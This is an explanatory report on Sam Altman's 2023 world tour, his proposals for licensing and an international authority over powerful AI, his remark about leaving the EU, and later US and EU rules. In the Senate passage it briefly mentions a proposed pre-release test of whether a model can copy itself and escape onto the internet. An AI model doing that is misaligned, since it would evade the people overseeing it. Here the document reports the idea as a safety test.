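# Sam Altman's 2023 world tour and his call for AI regulation

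## The tour: where Altman went and whom he met

In May and June 2023 Sam Altman, the chief executive of the American company OpenAI, toured six continents to meet political leaders, software developers and users of its products. He went partly to promote OpenAI. He also asked governments to write rules for the most powerful artificial intelligence (AI) systems, while the European Union was well into drafting its own.

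### OpenAI, ChatGPT and the draft AI Act

According to Qatar Foundation's *Sam Altman*, a biography from one of the tour's hosts, Altman co-founded OpenAI in 2015 as a nonprofit research laboratory, and the nonprofit still governed the company. OpenAI released the chatbot ChatGPT in November 2022. Kahn (2023) wrote in *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman credits Elon Musk with teaching him the importance* that no consumer software had ever spread faster. OpenAI released a stronger model, GPT-4, in March 2023. Later that month the Future of Life Institute, a campaigning organisation, published an open letter asking laboratories to pause work on anything more powerful than GPT-4, and thousands of people signed it.

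On 16 May Altman testified to a panel of the US Senate Judiciary Committee that a public agency should license the most powerful AI systems. The hearing was his first public appearance on Capitol Hill, according to Axios' *OpenAI's Altman to testify at Senate hearing next week* (2023), but members of Congress already knew him. By early June he had discussed AI with at least 100 of them, according to The New York Times' *How Sam Altman Stormed Washington to Set the A.I. Agenda* (2023).

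The European Union had started earlier. In April 2021 its executive, the European Commission, proposed the AI Act, a law that sorts AI systems by the risk of their use. According to a Quartz article on Altman's travels, the draft banned a few uses outright, such as social scoring, or rating people based on surveillance. High-risk systems, such as recruitment tools and medical devices, would have to meet requirements, including some on data. For lower-risk systems, the draft required little beyond telling people when they are dealing with a machine and labeling deepfakes.

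A model such as GPT-4 is hard to rank in this scheme because it has no single use. In the spring of 2023 members of the European Parliament therefore added separate duties for foundation models, their term for powerful models that developers can adapt to many tasks. Two committees backed that text on 11 May, and the full Parliament was due to vote on 14 June. It would then have to agree a final version with the governments of the member states. This made the European leg of the tour especially important, since Spain, Poland, France and Germany each had a vote on the law and Spain was about to chair the governments' side of the talks.

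### The plan, the count and the leaders

Altman announced the trip in March. 80 Level's *OpenAI CEO To Go on Global Tour* (2023) reported that he planned to visit 16 cities on five continents, and by mid-April ETCentric's *OpenAI’s Altman Talks Up Machine Learning on Global Tour* (2023) listed 17, from Washington to Melbourne. OpenAI's *Insights from global conversations* (2023), a post of 29 June, gave the final count as 25 cities in 22 countries. Altman clearly added stops, since Lisbon, Warsaw, Berlin, Amman, Doha and Abu Dhabi are not on ETCentric's list. OpenAI did not name the 25 cities, so an outsider can confirm most of the route but not the total.

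Altman met Fumio Kishida, then Japan's prime minister, on 10 April, five weeks before the main journey, though some accounts include the meeting in the tour. When Altman returned to Tokyo in June, he spoke to students.

OpenAI also described meetings with "dozens of senior policymakers and heads of state". Most of the national leaders whose meetings are on record were heads of government. Emmanuel Macron, Isaac Herzog and Yoon Suk Yeol were heads of state, though Herzog's office is ceremonial.

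| Date (2023) | Place | Leader | What became public |
|---|---|---|---|
| 22 May | Madrid | Pedro Sánchez, prime minister of Spain | Sánchez's support for a global supervisory body and for the AI Act |
| By 23 May | Poland | Mateusz Morawiecki, prime minister | Topics only: a role for Polish companies, legal rules |
| 23 May | Paris | Emmanuel Macron, president of France | An agenda, issued beforehand |
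| 24 May | London | Rishi Sunak, prime minister of the UK | A joint statement with three AI companies |
| Probably 25 May | Berlin | Olaf Scholz, chancellor of Germany | Altman's brief description |
| 5 June | Israel | Isaac Herzog, president | Herzog's call for an international convention |
| 4 or 5 June | By telephone | Benjamin Netanyahu, prime minister of Israel | Netanyahu's pledge of a national AI strategy |
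| 6 June | UAE | Sheikh Maktoum bin Mohammed, deputy prime minister | Talk of partnerships, no agreement |
| 8 June | New Delhi | Narendra Modi, prime minister of India | A short post by Modi |
| 9 June | Seoul | Yoon Suk Yeol, president of South Korea | A written briefing on topics |

### From Rio to Paris

The Lemann Foundation, a Brazilian charity, invited Altman to Rio de Janeiro, where he took questions at the Museum of Tomorrow in mid-May. He told the audience he was travelling because people needed to start deciding how they wanted the technology to work. Societies normally have a few generations to absorb a technological revolution, he said, but this time they might have ten years. The foundation's Cintra also reported, in *Five Highlights from the Meeting with Sam Altman, CEO of OpenAI*, that he conceded many jobs would disappear.

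Altman was in Lagos on 19 May. BusinessDay (2023) reported that he met students from the American International School and more than a dozen pupils from local schools at an event at the Muson Centre. He also spoke separately with Babajide Sanwo-Olu, the governor of Lagos state, at the US consul general's residence. Curto News' *Creator of ChatGPT travels the world to defend AI* reported that he went on to the Bilderberg meeting in Lisbon, a private annual gathering of politicians, executives and academics, held that year from 18 to 21 May. AI was on the agenda, but participants may not disclose who said what, so his contribution is unknown.

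Sánchez and Nadia Calviño, Spain's economy and digital minister, received Altman in Madrid on 22 May. The Spanish government's account, La Moncloa's *The President of the Government of Spain advocates guaranteeing Artificial Intelligence* (2023), mostly records Sánchez's arguments and omits Altman's replies. Sánchez defended the need for a global supervisory body and promised to make the AI Act a priority when Spain took over the presidency of the Council, the EU body in which national governments negotiate. Altman also gave a public talk to more than 600 people at IE University.

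The next day Altman visited two capitals. In Warsaw he appeared at the University of Warsaw with two Polish colleagues, OpenAI's co-founder Wojciech Zaremba and the researcher Szymon Sidor, as guests of the research centre IDEAS NCBR (2023). He was looking for a site for a European office, which he told Bloomberg News would be for research and engineering, "not a regulatory one". He had also met Prime Minister Morawiecki, whose office, quoted in Polskie Radio's *OpenAI eyes Poland for new office location, praises local IT talent* (2023), listed as topics the development of AI, the chances for Polish companies to take part and "issues related to legal regulations".

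In Paris, Altman met Macron at the Élysée palace. The president's office had announced that the two would discuss France's place in the global AI race and European-level regulation, according to a Reuters preview in The Star, *France's Macron to host meeting with OpenAI CEO Sam Altman in Paris* (2023). A news agency photograph in Tech Monitor confirms that the meeting took place on 23 May.

### London, 24 May

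The queue for Altman's talk at University College London stretched from the 985-seat basement auditorium up several flights of stairs and most of the way down the block. Beside it, Kahn found half a dozen young men using signs to ask OpenAI to abandon artificial general intelligence, meaning AI as capable as humans at most mental tasks. One of them accused Altman through a megaphone of having a Messiah complex. Alistair Stewart, a 27-year-old graduate student who helped organise the protest, wanted a pause on systems more powerful than GPT-4 until researchers had "solved alignment", meaning found a way to stop a superintelligent system from harming humanity. Stewart cited a survey in which 48% of AI experts put the chance of human extinction or a similarly grave outcome at 10% or more. He hoped public concern would push politicians to regulate.

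Inside, admirers mobbed Altman for selfies and business advice. When a reporter asked whether this was normal, an OpenAI press officer replied that it had been like this nearly everywhere. Altman's views were closer to those of the few protesters than the scene suggests. He told the hall that the largest systems, those that could give rise to superintelligence, should be treated at least as seriously as nuclear material. But at the Technical University of Munich the next day, he spoke against pausing the development of powerful systems.

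After the lecture, Altman met Sunak, who had also invited the chief executives of two of OpenAI's main competitors, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic. Chloe Smith, the Secretary of State for Science, Innovation and Technology, joined them. Sunak and the executives issued a joint statement, the UK Government's *PM meeting with leading CEOs in AI* (2023), which identifies the executives only by company.

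The group discussed risks ranging from disinformation and national security to "existential threats", or dangers to human survival. The phrase was notable because it appeared in a text shared by a head of government and three leading developers. Within two weeks, Altman also signed a public warning from hundreds of scientists and executives about the danger AI poses to humanity.

The statement gives less detail about what anyone would do about these risks. The executives agreed to work closely with the Foundation Model Taskforce, a new government body with £100 million in start-up funding, whose job was to use AI in public services and develop approaches to AI safety. They also discussed voluntary measures the laboratories were considering, without listing any, and possible routes to international cooperation. Nobody took on a legal duty or a deadline. Sunak presented the UK's light approach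 as deliberate, an "agile response" that would keep pace with the technology. Two days earlier Sánchez had argued for a binding European law, so Altman heard two rather different ideas of regulation in the same week.

### Munich, Berlin and the second visit to Paris

People booked all 1,100 seats for Altman's Munich talk within half an hour. The university, TUM (2023), called it his only public event in Germany and dated it 25 May, which clarifies a news agency report of 26 May that has him speaking "today". That report, The Vibes' *OpenAI boss urges EU to be ‘proactive’ with AI regulation* (2023), is also the source for his meeting with Scholz in Berlin before the talk. The report doesn't give the day of the meeting, but Altman was in London the evening before the talk, so they most likely met on the morning of 25 May. Altman said they discussed how to gain the benefits of regulation without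 restricting innovation too much.

On Friday 26 May Altman was in Paris again, Worldcrunch reported. That day he withdrew a remark he had made in London that OpenAI might leave the EU. He had cancelled his stop in Brussels, but he did meet Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission.

### The Middle East and Asia

The second half of the tour began in Israel. On 5 June Altman met President Herzog with three senior colleagues, including Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist, and Anna Makanju, its vice-president for public policy. Herzog compared developing AI to developing nuclear weapons and asked for an international convention and an organisation to deal with AI, according to the transcript in the Embassy of Israel's *President Herzog meets OpenAI CEO Sam Altman*. He also admitted that he had asked ChatGPT what to discuss with Altman.

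Al-Monitor's *Israel’s Netanyahu calls Elon Musk, Sam Altman, pledges national AI strategy* (2023) shows that Netanyahu and Altman spoke only by telephone. According to Israel National News, the call followed reports that Altman had refused to meet the prime minister. Netanyahu announced the call himself, but the claim that Altman refused to meet him rests on those reports.

By that evening Altman was in Amman, speaking to more than 500 young Jordanians, and on 6 June he spoke in Doha and Abu Dhabi. His emphasis shifted with the setting. At Tel Aviv University he had warned of a superintelligence "not really well aligned" with society's needs arriving in the coming decade (The Hill, *OpenAI boss 'heartened' by talks with world leaders*, 2023). In Amman the same day, he stressed that ChatGPT would never be as dangerous as some people think, according to his host, Al Hussein Technical University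 (2023). These statements left the two audiences with different impressions, though they are compatible because the first concerns a future system and the second an existing product.

In the UAE he met Sheikh Maktoum bin Mohammed, the finance minister, to discuss partnerships between the government and OpenAI, according to Dubai Protocol's *Maktoum bin Mohammed meets with CEO of company behind ChatGPT* (2023). Middle East AI News' *Sam Altman's Middle East tour* observed that in barely three days across four countries Altman had signed no deals and offered no new ideas, and that his meetings with policymakers seemed friendly and without a strict agenda.

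In India, Altman spent an hour with Prime Minister Modi on 8 June and said afterwards that they had discussed the country's opportunities and the need to think about global regulation. In his public reply, reproduced by the Prime Minister's Office (2023), Modi talked about India's technology sector, young people and "digital transformation" but did not mention regulation. Rajeev Chandrasekhar, the minister of state for information technology, was blunter. The Quint's *From Modi's Office to IIIT Delhi* quoted him as saying that Altman was a smart man with his own ideas about regulation, that India had smart brains too, and that a "United Nations of AI" would not stop India from making its own rules.

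Altman talked with President Yoon for about an hour in Seoul on 9 June. The presidential office's briefing, summarised in Asia Business Daily's *Sam Altman Meeting President Yoon*, covered the risks of AI, international rules and cooperation with Korean start-ups. The Korea Times (2023) reported that Altman also suggested South Korea could help advance the technology behind ChatGPT by making more advanced chips. He spoke at Keio University in Tokyo on 12 June and to at least 1,000 people at Singapore Management University on 13 June, where he said one reason for the trip was to escape the Silicon Valley bubble. Indonesia and Australia were next on his schedule. OpenAI later counted six continents on the tour, which would be correct only if he reached Australia.

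### OpenAI's own account and the private meetings

In its post of 29 June, OpenAI mixed findings with promotion. It began with satisfied users, such as Nigerian pupils who studied with ChatGPT and a French grocery chain that used OpenAI's tools to reduce food waste. The company reported that people everywhere hoped for better education and healthcare and worried about misinformation, lost jobs and the security risks of stronger models. Many asked what OpenAI did with customers' data. It answered that it did not train models on data from customers of its API, the interface through which developers build on its models, and that ChatGPT users could opt out. It promised better performance in languages other than English, more work on testing models before release, and ways to trace AI-generated content.

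OpenAI described what it had heard from government leaders as "remarkably consistent". It said they wanted the benefits of AI, guardrails against present and future risks, and safety commitments from the leading laboratories, and that they supported exploring a global framework for powerful future systems. The public record supports part of this account. Sánchez and Herzog both asked for an international body, and Sunak sought the laboratories' cooperation. But Spain, the UK and India had given Altman three different answers about who should create the guardrails.

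It is harder to establish how strongly Altman pressed his own views in private. Most governments released topics, photographs or their own leader's remarks, but none of these accounts includes a transcript of the closed discussions or shows whether he asked Sánchez, Morawiecki, Macron or Scholz to change particular articles of the AI Act, or what any of them replied. Altman told the students at Keio that he had begun the trip sceptical about early global cooperation on existential risk and was finishing it "quite optimistic". He said only that the conversations behind this change of mind had "progressed quite well", according to Inquirer's *OpenAI CEO says 'optimistic' on global AI coordination* (2023).

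## What Altman asked governments to do

Altman made two proposals within a week. On 16 May 2023 he asked the US Senate for a federal agency to license the most capable AI models. On 22 May, the day he met Sánchez in Madrid, OpenAI published *Governance of superintelligence* (2023), in which he and two colleagues called for an international authority over superintelligence. Both plans include audits and exempt weaker models. Congress could have created the agency alone, but the international authority would need agreement among countries.

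### The federal licence

Senator John Kennedy of Louisiana asked the witnesses which two or three rules they would make if they were king or queen for a day. According to the transcript in Digital Watch's *Oversight of AI* (2023), Altman wanted a new agency that would license "any effort above a certain scale of capabilities" and could take the licence away. Models would have to pass specific safety tests before release, including a test of whether a model can copy itself and escape onto the internet. Experts independent of both the company and the agency would then audit whether the model met the standards.

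Taken literally, this would let a government intervene at two points. A company would need a permit to work at the top level, and each of its models would have to pass tests before customers could use it. When Senator Jon Ossoff asked whether the law should forbid a dangerous capability in itself or only the harmful act, Altman said both.

How widely the scheme would apply depends on its threshold, which Altman did not specify. He told Ossoff that the easiest measure would be compute, the amount of computing power that goes into a model, with a limit that could change as algorithms became more efficient. He preferred a capability threshold, which he thought harder to define but more accurate. A developer knows its compute budget before training starts, but compute is only a rough guide to what a model can do. Capabilities matter more for safety, but nobody can test them until a model exists,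 which makes it hard to use them to decide who needs a permit to develop one.

When Ossoff pressed him for examples, Altman suggested a model that could help create novel biological agents, or one that could manipulate a person's behaviour or beliefs. The second example is hard to reconcile with what he had just told Senator Mazie Hirono, that the licence was "not for what these models are capable of today" but for systems approaching artificial general intelligence. GPT-4 could already write persuasive text, so a regulator who applied the example strictly might have had to license it immediately. Altman had asked to answer in writing and was speaking off the cuff, so it would be unfair to treat his examples as a drafted rule. But a senator drafting a bill would still have had to work out the hardest part, which capabilities should require a licence, without his help.

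Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist who testified alongside Altman, proposed a safety review before any wide release, like the US Food and Drug Administration's review of medicines. The review would apply to a product released to 100 million people even if its capabilities were modest. Christina Montgomery of IBM, who also testified, wanted rules for how AI is used, and praised the draft AI Act for taking that approach. Altman's plan would have covered far fewer products than either of theirs, but it would have given the government more power than Montgomery's would over the few companies building the most advanced AI.

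### The international authority

Altman also told the senators that the US should go first but that "to be effective we do need something global", as quoted in DW's *ChatGPT chief urges AI regulation in US Senate testimony*. In their post of 22 May, he and his OpenAI co-founders Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever thought it conceivable that within ten years AI would exceed expert skill in most domains and do as much productive work as one of the largest corporations. They wanted a global body, "something like an IAEA", for superintelligence, which they defined as systems far more capable than even artificial general intelligence. The International Atomic Energy Agency sends inspectors to check that states do not divert nuclear material to weapons.

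The new authority would oversee any project whose capability, or use of resources such as compute, exceeded a threshold. Its inspectors could examine systems, require audits and test for compliance with safety standards. It could also restrict how widely a developer deployed a system and set the level of security around it. Those controls would go beyond the powers of the IAEA, which verifies and reports but leaves governments and the UN Security Council to act on violations. Nuclear inspectors also have a material they can measure. For AI, Altman and his colleagues suggested tracking compute and energy use, which is plausible for the largest projects because big data centres are hard to hide.

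The three wanted the authority to concentrate on existential risk and leave questions such as what an AI may say to individual countries. Companies and open-source projects would be able to develop models below a "significant capability threshold" without licences or audits of this kind. The three also wanted strong public oversight of the most powerful systems, but admitted they did not yet know how to design it.

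They expected to reach the authority in stages. Companies would first adopt some of its likely requirements voluntarily, and individual countries could then implement them. They also suggested, more radically, that the leading developers could agree to limit how fast frontier AI capability grew each year. Alternatively, governments could set up a joint project that would include many of the existing efforts.

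### Three models under the proposed rules

Suppose a large laboratory trains a successor to GPT-4 with far more compute, and in testing the model gives real help with designing a virus. The model would exceed a threshold based on either compute or capability. The laboratory would need a federal licence and could release the model only if it passed the capability tests. Outside auditors would check the results. If the international authority existed, its inspectors could examine the system and limit its deployment.

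Under Altman's proposal, a start-up that trains a small model to summarise contracts would need no licence or audit, although he allowed that smaller developers might still face some rules. Critics said licensing would shut out OpenAI's rivals, but it would affect this start-up only if it tried to build a much more capable model. If the start-up instead trained its small model on biological data and the result could help create a new pathogen, a capability threshold would cover the model even though it fell below a compute threshold. This is probably the best argument for Altman's preference for capability thresholds.

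An open-source project publishes its model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, for anyone to download. The OpenAI post gives the project the same freedom as the start-up below the threshold, but no exemption above it. Enforcement is harder for open-source models because an agency can withdraw the publisher's licence but cannot recall the copies. Nearly all the protection therefore has to come from tests before publication, and the post offers no separate rule for this case.

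### What he told different audiences

In London on 24 May, Altman said he preferred "something between the traditional European approach and the traditional U.S. approach" (Perrigo, 2023, *OpenAI Could Quit Europe Over New AI Rules, CEO Sam Altman Warns*). He also objected that day that the draft AI Act might class GPT-4 as a high-risk system. In Paris he approved of licensing and safety standards. He again cited the IAEA as a model in Abu Dhabi and recommended a nationally funded AI effort in Delhi. By the time he reached Tokyo, he was optimistic about global cooperation.

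Most of what Altman said is consistent if his principle was to regulate the strongest future systems strictly and present ones lightly. He could then ask for licences in Washington and, eight days later in London, object to heavy duties for GPT-4. His advice in Delhi and his suggestion in Seoul that Korea make more advanced chips were about industrial policy, so they aren't evidence either way.

Altman was less consistent in Munich, where he opposed a pause three days after publishing the idea of an annual limit on the growth of capabilities. A limit is milder than a pause, but the post gives no rate, and a low enough one would have much the same effect. The position he described in London was "between" the European and American approaches only in that it combined a very strict rule for a few developers with a very light one for everybody else. A licence that an agency can revoke is arguably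 stricter than anything the draft AI Act required of a model like GPT-4, while the exemption for everything weaker is close to American practice.

### Harms that already exist

The exemption for present systems matters a great deal if those systems already do harm. At the Trade and Technology Council, where the US and the EU coordinate policy, Gemma Galdón-Clavell, who runs a firm that audits algorithms, objected that talk of future catastrophe distracts from present harms. Brando Benifei, an Italian politician who helped lead the European Parliament's work on the AI Act, answered that the law must deal with both.

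Some of the Senate testimony supports Galdón-Clavell. Montgomery, who was wary of waiting for a new agency, said that "we don't want to slow down regulation to address real risks right now". Senators brought up faked images, election disinformation and the lack of research on unfair treatment in languages other than English. In the post six days later, Altman and his colleagues thought the risks of current systems were "commensurate with other Internet technologies" and society's likely approaches to them were appropriate. That comparison isn't very reassuring, because Senator Christopher Coons had told the Senate hearing that Congress had "demonstrably failed" to regulate social media.

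Altman also addressed present harms. He told the senators that a requirement to label AI-generated images would be "a great policy", and that people should be able to keep their data out of training. In London he worried about disinformation tailored to a person's biases, although he thought social media platforms mattered more than language models because they spread it. But he reserved the stronger powers of licensing and inspection for future systems. Benifei's answer seems right, because even a good licensing law for frontier models could do almost nothing for someone whom a recruitment tool had unfairly rejected. The Parliament's draft reflected his answer by covering both foundation models and risky uses.

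### Altman's later position

Altman returned to the Senate on 8 May 2025 for a Commerce Committee hearing on how the US could win the AI race. The committee's chairman, Ted Cruz, asked how harmful it would be for America to follow the EU and create a "heavy-handed prior approval" process for AI. Altman replied, "I think that would be disastrous" (Lima-Strong, 2025, *Transcript*). Senator Maria Cantwell asked the four witnesses whether the National Institute of Standards and Technology, a US government agency, needed to set standards. The other three said yes, but Altman said "I don't think we need it" and added that it could be helpful.

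Senator Brian Schatz then asked Altman whether self-regulation was enough. "No, I think some policy is good," Altman said, but he added that he had become more afraid that policy could go too far. He also agreed with Senator Amy Klobuchar that regulation should be based on risk.

Fortune (2025) called the testimony "worlds away" from Altman's 2023 appearance. Part of the difference comes from Cruz's question, which was about a European-style system and invited a negative answer. Altman could have opposed such a system and still wanted a narrow licence for the strongest models. But the 2023 plan also required prior approval, since a model had to pass tests before release, and he made no exception for it in his reply to Cruz. In 2025 he still accepted the general case for regulation but no longer defended prior approval, its strictest form.

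His emphasis shifted again in 2026. In July he and other industry leaders supported pacing the advance of AI capabilities (CBS News, *Workers at leading AI companies call for a slowdown in AI development*). In September he wrote that OpenAI would slow down without waiting for Congress, and that pacing did not mean stopping (Constantin 2026, *Sam Altman: OpenAI won't wait for Congress to slow AI down*). OpenAI then called for a US-led global coalition on AI safety (Ruberry 2026, *OpenAI calls for global US-led coalition on AI safety*).

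Stanciuc (2026) wrote in *Sam Altman tells UN Security Council OpenAI will slow down* that on 23 September Altman asked the council for global standards and said no level of catastrophic AI risk was acceptable. These appeals are closer to the May 2023 post, with its limit on the pace of development and call for international action, than to the licence he had described to Kennedy.

### Voluntary audits in place of a licence

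The US government chose a voluntary approach. On 2 June 2026 President Trump signed an executive order, *Promoting Advanced AI Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026), which creates a kind of capability threshold. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models count as "covered frontier models" through a classified assessment of their cyber capabilities. Developers can then give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners.

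This threshold is narrower than the one Altman wanted, which would also have covered biological risks. Developers do not have to take part. Under Section 3(c), nothing in that part of the order authorises a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models, though Congress could still pass a licensing law.

In late September 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed an accord with Trump on internal controls, audits and board oversight, also voluntary, as Mascellino (2026) reported in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*. The accord had no deadlines until December, when the companies and the administration agreed on some, according to Stan (2026) in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*. By 31 December, each company is to form an internal team to monitor model safety,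 hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for technical safety controls. By 31 January 2027, each is to have minimum internal standards for those controls and aim to hold a meeting of an independent board committee that reviews compliance. The auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

Independent audits, one of the three things Altman had asked Kennedy for, are close to happening. However, they are much weaker than what he proposed in 2023, when he also wanted an agency that could take away a company's licence. Under the accord, the company hires the auditor and has no licence that could be revoked. The White House was considering whether to make the framework binding, according to Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises*.

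As of early December 2026, no US agency licenses AI models by capability, and no international body has the inspection powers that Altman, Brockman and Sutskever described. They had expected companies to begin by voluntarily adopting parts of a future agency's requirements, and three and a half years later the six signatories are roughly at that stage.

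## The remark about leaving the EU and its withdrawal

On 24 May 2023, eight days after asking the US Senate to create a licensing agency, Altman told reporters in London that OpenAI would stop operating in the European Union if it could not comply with the AI Act. On 26 May he wrote that the company had no plans to leave. The episode is the tour's clearest public record of his objections to a specific bill.

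### Wednesday 24 May: London

Altman made the remark on the sidelines of his talk at University College London. "We're gonna try to comply," he told Perrigo, TIME's correspondent, though he had "a lot" of criticisms of the draft law's wording. He said OpenAI would meet the requirements for high-risk systems if it could, "and if we can't, we'll cease operating". He repeated that the company would try, but said "there are technical limits to what's possible". He called the law "not inherently flawed" and said the subtle details mattered.

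The Financial Times printed a shorter version of the remark, which The Verge repeated in a report excerpted on downes.ca: "We will try to comply, but if we can't comply we will cease operating." Altman was talking to several reporters, so the two publications may have recorded the same answer.

He was more critical when he spoke to Reuters. He said the draft "would be over-regulating" but added that "we have heard it's going to get pulled back". He said lawmakers might do this by, for example, "changing the definition of general purpose AI systems" (Reuters, 2023). He did not say who had told him that lawmakers would soften the draft.

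### What he objected to

Altman mainly objected to the high-risk label. The draft defined high-risk systems by their use, but Perrigo reported that its wording might also cover ChatGPT and GPT-4. OpenAI had already argued that a general-purpose system is not high-risk in itself, including in a White Paper it sent to EU officials in 2022.

A company that makes recruitment software can test it for that purpose. OpenAI cannot list everything its customers will do with GPT-4, so it would struggle to show that the model was safe for every high-risk use. This may be what Altman meant by technical limits. He may also have meant the data requirements, which are hard to meet for a model trained on more text than anyone could check. None of the published quotations includes an example, so lawmakers could not tell whether he thought a requirement was impossible or just expensive.

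The high-risk label was also only one possible outcome, because the Parliament's committees had already backed separate duties for foundation models. Newman, Miller and Hughes (2023) reported in *OpenAI's Altman embarks on global charm offensive with AI regulators* that these duties would require developers to disclose when content was AI-generated, prevent their models from generating illegal content and publish summaries of the copyrighted data they had trained on. But Altman could not know which approach would survive the talks with national governments.

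Altman's point about the definition of general-purpose AI is harder to assess because he did not say what wording he wanted or whether it would have excluded GPT-4. Reuters described the category as covering tools with more than one application, which would include almost any large language model. A narrower definition would have freed some developers from the duties attached to the category.

Several news reports linked Altman's remark to the duty to disclose copyrighted training material. Reuters mentioned that duty near the top of its story, but as background in its own words, and Altman's quoted remarks from London do not mention copyright. He spoke of "a lot" of criticisms, which could include this provision, and OpenAI may well have disliked it too. But his quoted words give no evidence that it was the reason he might leave. The provision was already a compromise, since some lawmakers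 had first wanted to ban copyrighted material from training altogether, according to Reuters' *ChatGPT maker’s threat to quit EU draws lawmaker backlash* (2023).

### Thursday 25 May: the European replies

Thierry Breton, the European commissioner for industry, responded on Twitter the next day, after the Financial Times had quoted Altman. "There is no point in attempting blackmail," he wrote, rejecting the idea that a clear framework was holding up generative AI in Europe. AFP reported that he also pointed to his plan for a voluntary pact to help companies prepare while lawmakers finished the Act. In a Reuters interview carried by Rappler, he said the rules existed for the security and well-being of citizens and "cannot be bargained".

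Breton's second reply overstated how fixed the rules were. The Parliament and the governments still had months of bargaining over the text ahead, and companies were free to lobby both. Brad Smith, the president of OpenAI's largest backer, Microsoft, seemed to expect changes. He said the same day that he was optimistic that "reason will prevail" and that the final Act would be an acceptable compromise.

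Three members of the European Parliament who had worked on the law also replied through Reuters. Dragos Tudorache, a Romanian leading the drafting, contradicted Altman's claim that lawmakers would pull the draft back. "I don't see any dilution happening anytime soon," he said, and he invited Altman to put his concerns to the Parliament. Kim van Sparrentak of the Netherlands warned fellow lawmakers against being "blackmailed by American companies". She added that if OpenAI could not meet basic requirements on data governance, transparency, safety and security, its systems "aren't fit for the European market".

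Sergey Lagodinsky, a German member of the European Parliament, was calmer. He said Altman might be pushing his agenda in individual countries, but Brussels' plans were "in full swing". He expected some amendments but doubted they would change the overall direction.

Van Sparrentak agreed with Altman that a company unable to comply would have to leave the EU, but disagreed about whose problem that was. Tudorache defended the new provisions as mainly about transparency and saw no reason for a company to avoid them. His defense answers an objection to disclosing training data better than an objection to the high-risk label.

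Altman was in Munich by then, and his tone was friendlier. He said that regulators should usually wait and see, but that AI was an area "where we should be proactive", according to DW's *OpenAI CEO rolls back threat to quit Europe over regulation* (2023).

### Friday 26 May: the tweet and the Paris speech

On Friday Altman tweeted that it had been a "very productive week of conversations in Europe about how to best regulate AI". He wrote that OpenAI was excited to continue operating there and "of course" had "no plans to leave". TheWrap's *OpenAI CEO Backtracks on Talk of Abandoning Europe* dated the tweet to Thursday night, presumably because it was still Thursday in the United States.

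In Paris that day he said OpenAI wanted "to make sure it is able to comply". He also said that most of the proposals for "licensing frameworks and safety standards makes total sense". Bloomberg News' *OpenAI’s CEO Says He Plans to Comply With EU Regulation* (2023) interpreted the second comment as being about AI regulation worldwide, so it does not show that he had come to support the draft Act. He had only stopped talking about what OpenAI would do if it could not comply, and had not withdrawn his criticism of the high-risk label.

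### Brussels and the meeting with von der Leyen

Two people familiar with the matter told Reuters that Altman had planned to visit Brussels that week but cancelled. Neither publicly gave a reason or a date for the cancellation, and OpenAI did not respond to Reuters' request for comment, so it is unclear whether he cancelled because of the argument with Breton or had already cancelled before he spoke in London. Altman told TIME that he had met EU regulators during the tour, but did not name them.

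Skipping Brussels still looked bad, since Altman had met five national leaders. But he met von der Leyen, the Commission's president, on 1 June. According to Newman and colleagues, she tweeted afterwards that AI could improve lives but that "AI firms need to play their part" in reducing its risks. She did not mention his remark or any change to the draft in the tweet.

### A threat, a plain fact or a careless answer

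Breton and van Sparrentak took the remark as a threat, and the timing supports that reading. Altman made it three weeks before the full Parliament was due to vote, in the same week he was meeting leaders whose governments would then negotiate the final text. He had also told Reuters that the draft went too far and suggested what lawmakers could change. Nils Rauer, a technology partner at the law firm Pinsent Masons, told Reuters it was "no surprise" that Altman had spoken while lawmakers were working through their proposals.

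It would have been a weak threat, however. Rauer thought OpenAI was unlikely to leave because the EU was too important economically, with nearly 500 million people and an economy of 15 trillion euros. Lawmakers could reach the same conclusion. Altman also set no deadline and twice promised to try to comply, which would be unusual if he meant to pressure them.

The Decoder's *OpenAI has "no plans" to withdraw from EU, says Sam Altman* (2023) defended Altman, arguing that he was "just stating the obvious". A company that cannot obey a law has to stop operating or break it, and Altman said OpenAI would stop. European users could lose access to a chatbot because of regulation. Google was keeping its chatbot Bard out of Europe at the time, which The European Conservative's *EU Accuses OpenAI of Blackmail in AI Regulation Feud* attributed to uncertainty about the coming rules. In March the Italian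 data protection authority had shut ChatGPT down in Italy. The service returned only after OpenAI added privacy measures, which shows that the company preferred to adapt, even for one country.

This defence fits the wording well. It also explains why the tweet could follow so quickly, since a company can have no plans to leave and still be unable to stay under some future law. But it doesn't explain why Altman mentioned leaving at all. He could have criticised the high-risk label, as OpenAI had done before, without saying what would happen if the label stayed.

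Altman may have answered carelessly. He was speaking informally after a long event, and he dropped the point within two days without getting any visible concession. The backlash probably hastened the withdrawal, although OpenAI never said so. But carelessness can explain only the remark about leaving. His objections to the label and the definition were specific, and at least the objection to the label was established company policy.

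Altman was most likely lobbying openly for a narrower law and gave a blunt answer about compliance that he had not planned as a threat. It could still work as one, because lawmakers heard that a popular product might disappear if they left the text unchanged.

### What the adopted Act requires

The EU passed the Act in March 2024, and it entered into force that August. Its final text has separate rules for general-purpose AI models, which replaced the Parliament's category of foundation models. Providers of these models must have a copyright policy and publish a sufficiently detailed summary of the content they used for training, according to OPI, the Greek copyright organisation. They must also keep technical documentation.

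The Act adds duties for the most advanced models, which it calls models with systemic risk. Providers must evaluate and stress-test these models, protect them against cyberattack and report serious incidents. Huxiu's *欧盟首次对通用人工智能模型发出信息请求函，聚焦系统性风险* (2026), a Chinese legal commentary, lists these duties but notes that the definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used only for research and development before release.

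The law therefore met Altman's main objection. A model such as GPT-4 is not a high-risk system just because people could use it for something risky. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* treats the rules for general-purpose models and those for high-risk systems as separate regimes with separate timetables. A company that builds a recruitment tool on an OpenAI model can still face the high-risk rules because of what the tool does.

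The law did not meet his other objections as clearly. It kept a broad category for general-purpose AI, which includes GPT-4, according to Verdict. If Altman had hoped for a definition that excluded OpenAI, he did not get it. The law also kept the duty to disclose training material, but it requires a summary rather than a full list of works.

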